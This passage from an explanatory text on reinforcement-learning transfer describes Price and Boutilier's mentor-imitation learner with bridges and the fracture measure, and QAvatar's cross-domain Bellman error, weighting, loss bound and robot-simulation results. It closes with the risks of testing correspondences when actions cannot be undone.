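Ruling out the mentor's move can be too drastic. The learner without "east" can still get to the next cell by going north-east and then south. If it drops the mentor's guidance before discovering this, the high values beyond that cell no longer reach it, and it may stop exploring in that direction.

Price and Boutilier therefore have the learner look for a *bridge*, a short sequence of its own actions that rejoins the mentor's path farther along. The learner first checks whether it can build a bridge of at most k steps from actions whose effects it already knows. If so, it can safely drop the mentor's move. Otherwise it keeps the high value for now and takes random walks of k² steps, which end about k steps from the start on average. After n failed attempts it marks the gap as irreparable and stops searching.

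They tested these ideas on small grids, with k set to 3 and n to 20 in the first experiment. On an open ten-by-ten grid, where 5% of moves went astray, the learner that lacked "east" but used the feasibility test learned much faster than a learner with no mentor. Without the test, it occasionally reached the goal but kept getting stuck, and in the long run it did worse than the learner with no mentor.

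The test also helped when both agents had the same four moves but obstacles blocked the learner's way, so the same action had a different effect. Even when obstacles covered all but two cells on the mentor's path, a learner with the test built a parallel route beside it, though it then had only a small advantage over learning alone.

Bridges mattered most in a grid with a river three cells wide. Each step in the water carried a penalty of 0.2 and the goal gave a reward of 1, so a direct crossing was worthwhile despite its total penalty of 0.6. The mentor crossed by going east, which the learner couldn't do. A learner with only the feasibility test tried the river, lost points, correctly concluded that it couldn't copy the mentor, and then avoided the water for good. With bridge-building, the learner lost points for longer but found a way across and quickly settled on the best route. A learner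 with no mentor found the goal in only one run out of ten.

How much of the mentor's guidance remains useful depends on where the two agents differ as well as on how many differences there are. If the differences form a single block of cells, the rest of the path remains usable, but the same number scattered over the grid repeatedly interrupts the chain of values. Price and Boutilier propose a measure called *fracture*, which is the average distance from the states where the learner's and mentor's best actions differ to the nearest state where they agree.

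### Checking old values against new rewards

Price and Boutilier's learner needs a mentor in a task whose states match its own. QAvatar, the method in *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, instead starts from a value function learned in the source task and learns the mapping during training. In the small grid with the treasure, its loss could distinguish a good pairing from a bad one where dynamics cycle-consistency could not. QAvatar can also rely less on the source values when it finds no good mapping.

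Let Q(s, a) be the old estimate of the total reward that follows action a in state s. Let f and g translate the target's states and actions into the source's. The *cross-domain Bellman error* for a target state s and action a is

|Q(f(s), g(a)) − r(s, a) − γ × the average of Q(f(s′), g(a′))|

where r is the target's reward, s′ is the next target state and a′ is the action that the current policy takes there. The error measures how far the old values, read through the mapping, disagree with the new task's rewards and transitions. It is zero everywhere if they are right for the current policy.

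Suppose "up" works eight times in ten in the shaft. In the corridor, "right" from the middle cell is worth 1. In the shaft, "up" from the middle earns 0.8 on average, and two times in ten the agent stays in the middle, which is worth 1 under the corridor's values, discounted by 0.9. The total is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.98, so the error is 0.02.

QAvatar repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts in the target task and records what happens.
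2. It updates a new value function, learned only from the target.
3. It adjusts f and g to reduce the cross-domain Bellman error on these records.
4. It sets a weight w that divides its trust between the old and new value functions.
5. It makes actions with a high combined value more likely.

The weight is

w = e_new / (e_old + e_new)

where e_old is the average cross-domain Bellman error and e_new is the same kind of error for the new value function. The combined value is w times the old value plus 1 − w times the new one. Early in training the new value function is poor, so e_new might be 0.3 while e_old is 0.1, which gives the old values a weight of 0.75. If the new error later falls to 0.05 while the old one rises to 0.2, the weight drops to 0.2. Giving all the weight to whichever function has the smaller error would be better in theory, but the estimates are noisy and the weight would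 jump back and forth.

### What the guarantee is worth

The researchers prove that over T rounds, the average loss compared with the best policy is at most

(ln|A| + 1) / ((1 − γ)√T) + K × the average over rounds of (w × e_old + (1 − w) × e_new)

where |A| is the number of actions and K = 2C / ((1 − γ)³m). Here m is the smallest chance that an episode begins with any particular state and action, and C limits how much more often the best policy can reach a state and action than any other policy does. More rounds shrink the first term. The second term depends on how good the two value functions are.

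With the weight above, the bracket equals 2 × e_old × e_new / (e_old + e_new), which is never more than twice the smaller error. Even a very poor source can therefore at most double this term compared with learning from the target alone, which limits negative transfer, though only loosely.

The constant K is very large, however. On a five-by-five grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and every starting point equally likely, m is 0.01 and K is at least 200,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only if the average error is below 0.00005.

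Part of the reason is that small errors add up over the many steps the agent takes. If "up" works one time in ten, the cross-domain Bellman error in the middle of the shaft is only 0.09, but the old value of 1 is far above the true value of about 0.53. The loss bounds for imperfect homomorphisms were loose too.

### QAvatar in practice

For larger tasks, the researchers combined the method with soft actor-critic, a standard way of training robots in simulation. The table compares the combination with soft actor-critic trained from scratch and with an extension of dynamics cycle-consistency that ignores the target task's rewards. The figures are averages over five runs.

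| Source → target | Steps to a set score, QAvatar | Steps, from scratch | Final score, QAvatar | Final score, from scratch | Final score, effects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah with two legs → three | 126,000 | 176,000 | 11,586 | 10,986 | −253 |
| Ant with four legs → five | 206,000 | 346,000 | 2,859 | 1,620 | 778 |
| Opening a door with another robot arm | 48,000 | 98,000 | 217 | 95 | 8 |
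| Wiping a table with another robot arm | 72,000 | 98,000 | 77 | 48 | 1 |
| Reaching a goal, wheeled car → walking robot | 218,000 | 490,000 | 39 | 20 | 0 |

QAvatar reached the target score in 44% to 73% of the steps. Its final scores were also higher, although on the cheetah the difference was smaller than the spread between runs. The task was harder for the method in the last column because it received no rewards, and the researchers had to rebuild that method from its published description.

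The tests with poor sources are more relevant here. In one, an Ant had to run backwards, and the researchers ran QAvatar in two ways. When it could learn the mapping, it put a high weight on the old values, because the Ant's body is symmetrical from front to back and a reversed mapping turns running forwards into running backwards. When they made it pair every state and action with itself, the weight stayed low and the agent learned mainly from the target task.

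Each source gets a weight that shrinks as its error grows. When the researchers used a cheetah source that scored about 1,000, where a good one scores about 7,000, its weight fell to a small value by the end of training. Transferring from a one-legged hopping robot to wiping a table, two tasks with no evident structure in common, did no harm. The researchers also combined two partial sources, an Ant that couldn't use its front legs and one that couldn't use its back legs, to help a healthy Ant learn.

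All this costs about twice the computing time of learning from scratch, which is worth paying only if experience in the target is expensive.

### What a check cannot catch in time

Both methods detect a wrong correspondence by acting on it. Price and Boutilier's learner has to try its actions repeatedly in each doubtful state, and QAvatar's quickest success in the table took 48,000 steps. Both methods also check the correspondence only in the places the agent visits. If the agent's usual route avoids the one cell where an action has a new effect, its average error can be tiny until it changes route.

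More practice in the source task would not expose a rule like the one in Pong either. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle predicts correctly in every ordinary game. It fails to win the points it expects only when the opponent stands still, and by then it is losing.

Losing at Pong does little harm because the next game starts afresh. Hinrichs and Forbus's program could likewise drop a failed strategy because its hero died and began again. Price and Boutilier note that where moves can't be undone, a learner that strays from the mentor's path may have to wait for the task to restart before it can try again. QAvatar's proof assumes that an episode can begin with any state and any action, so every situation stays reachable. But an agent locked out of its hotel room or at the bottom of a pit may not get a restart.

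A cautious agent could begin by testing the parts of a correspondence that involve reversible actions, for example by stepping left and then back. This would show which way the buttons move it, but not whether there is a pit at the end of the route. Watching a mentor carries no risk for the agent and can show it a safe way round. But if the mentor always walks round the pit, the agent never sees what happens to someone who walks into it.
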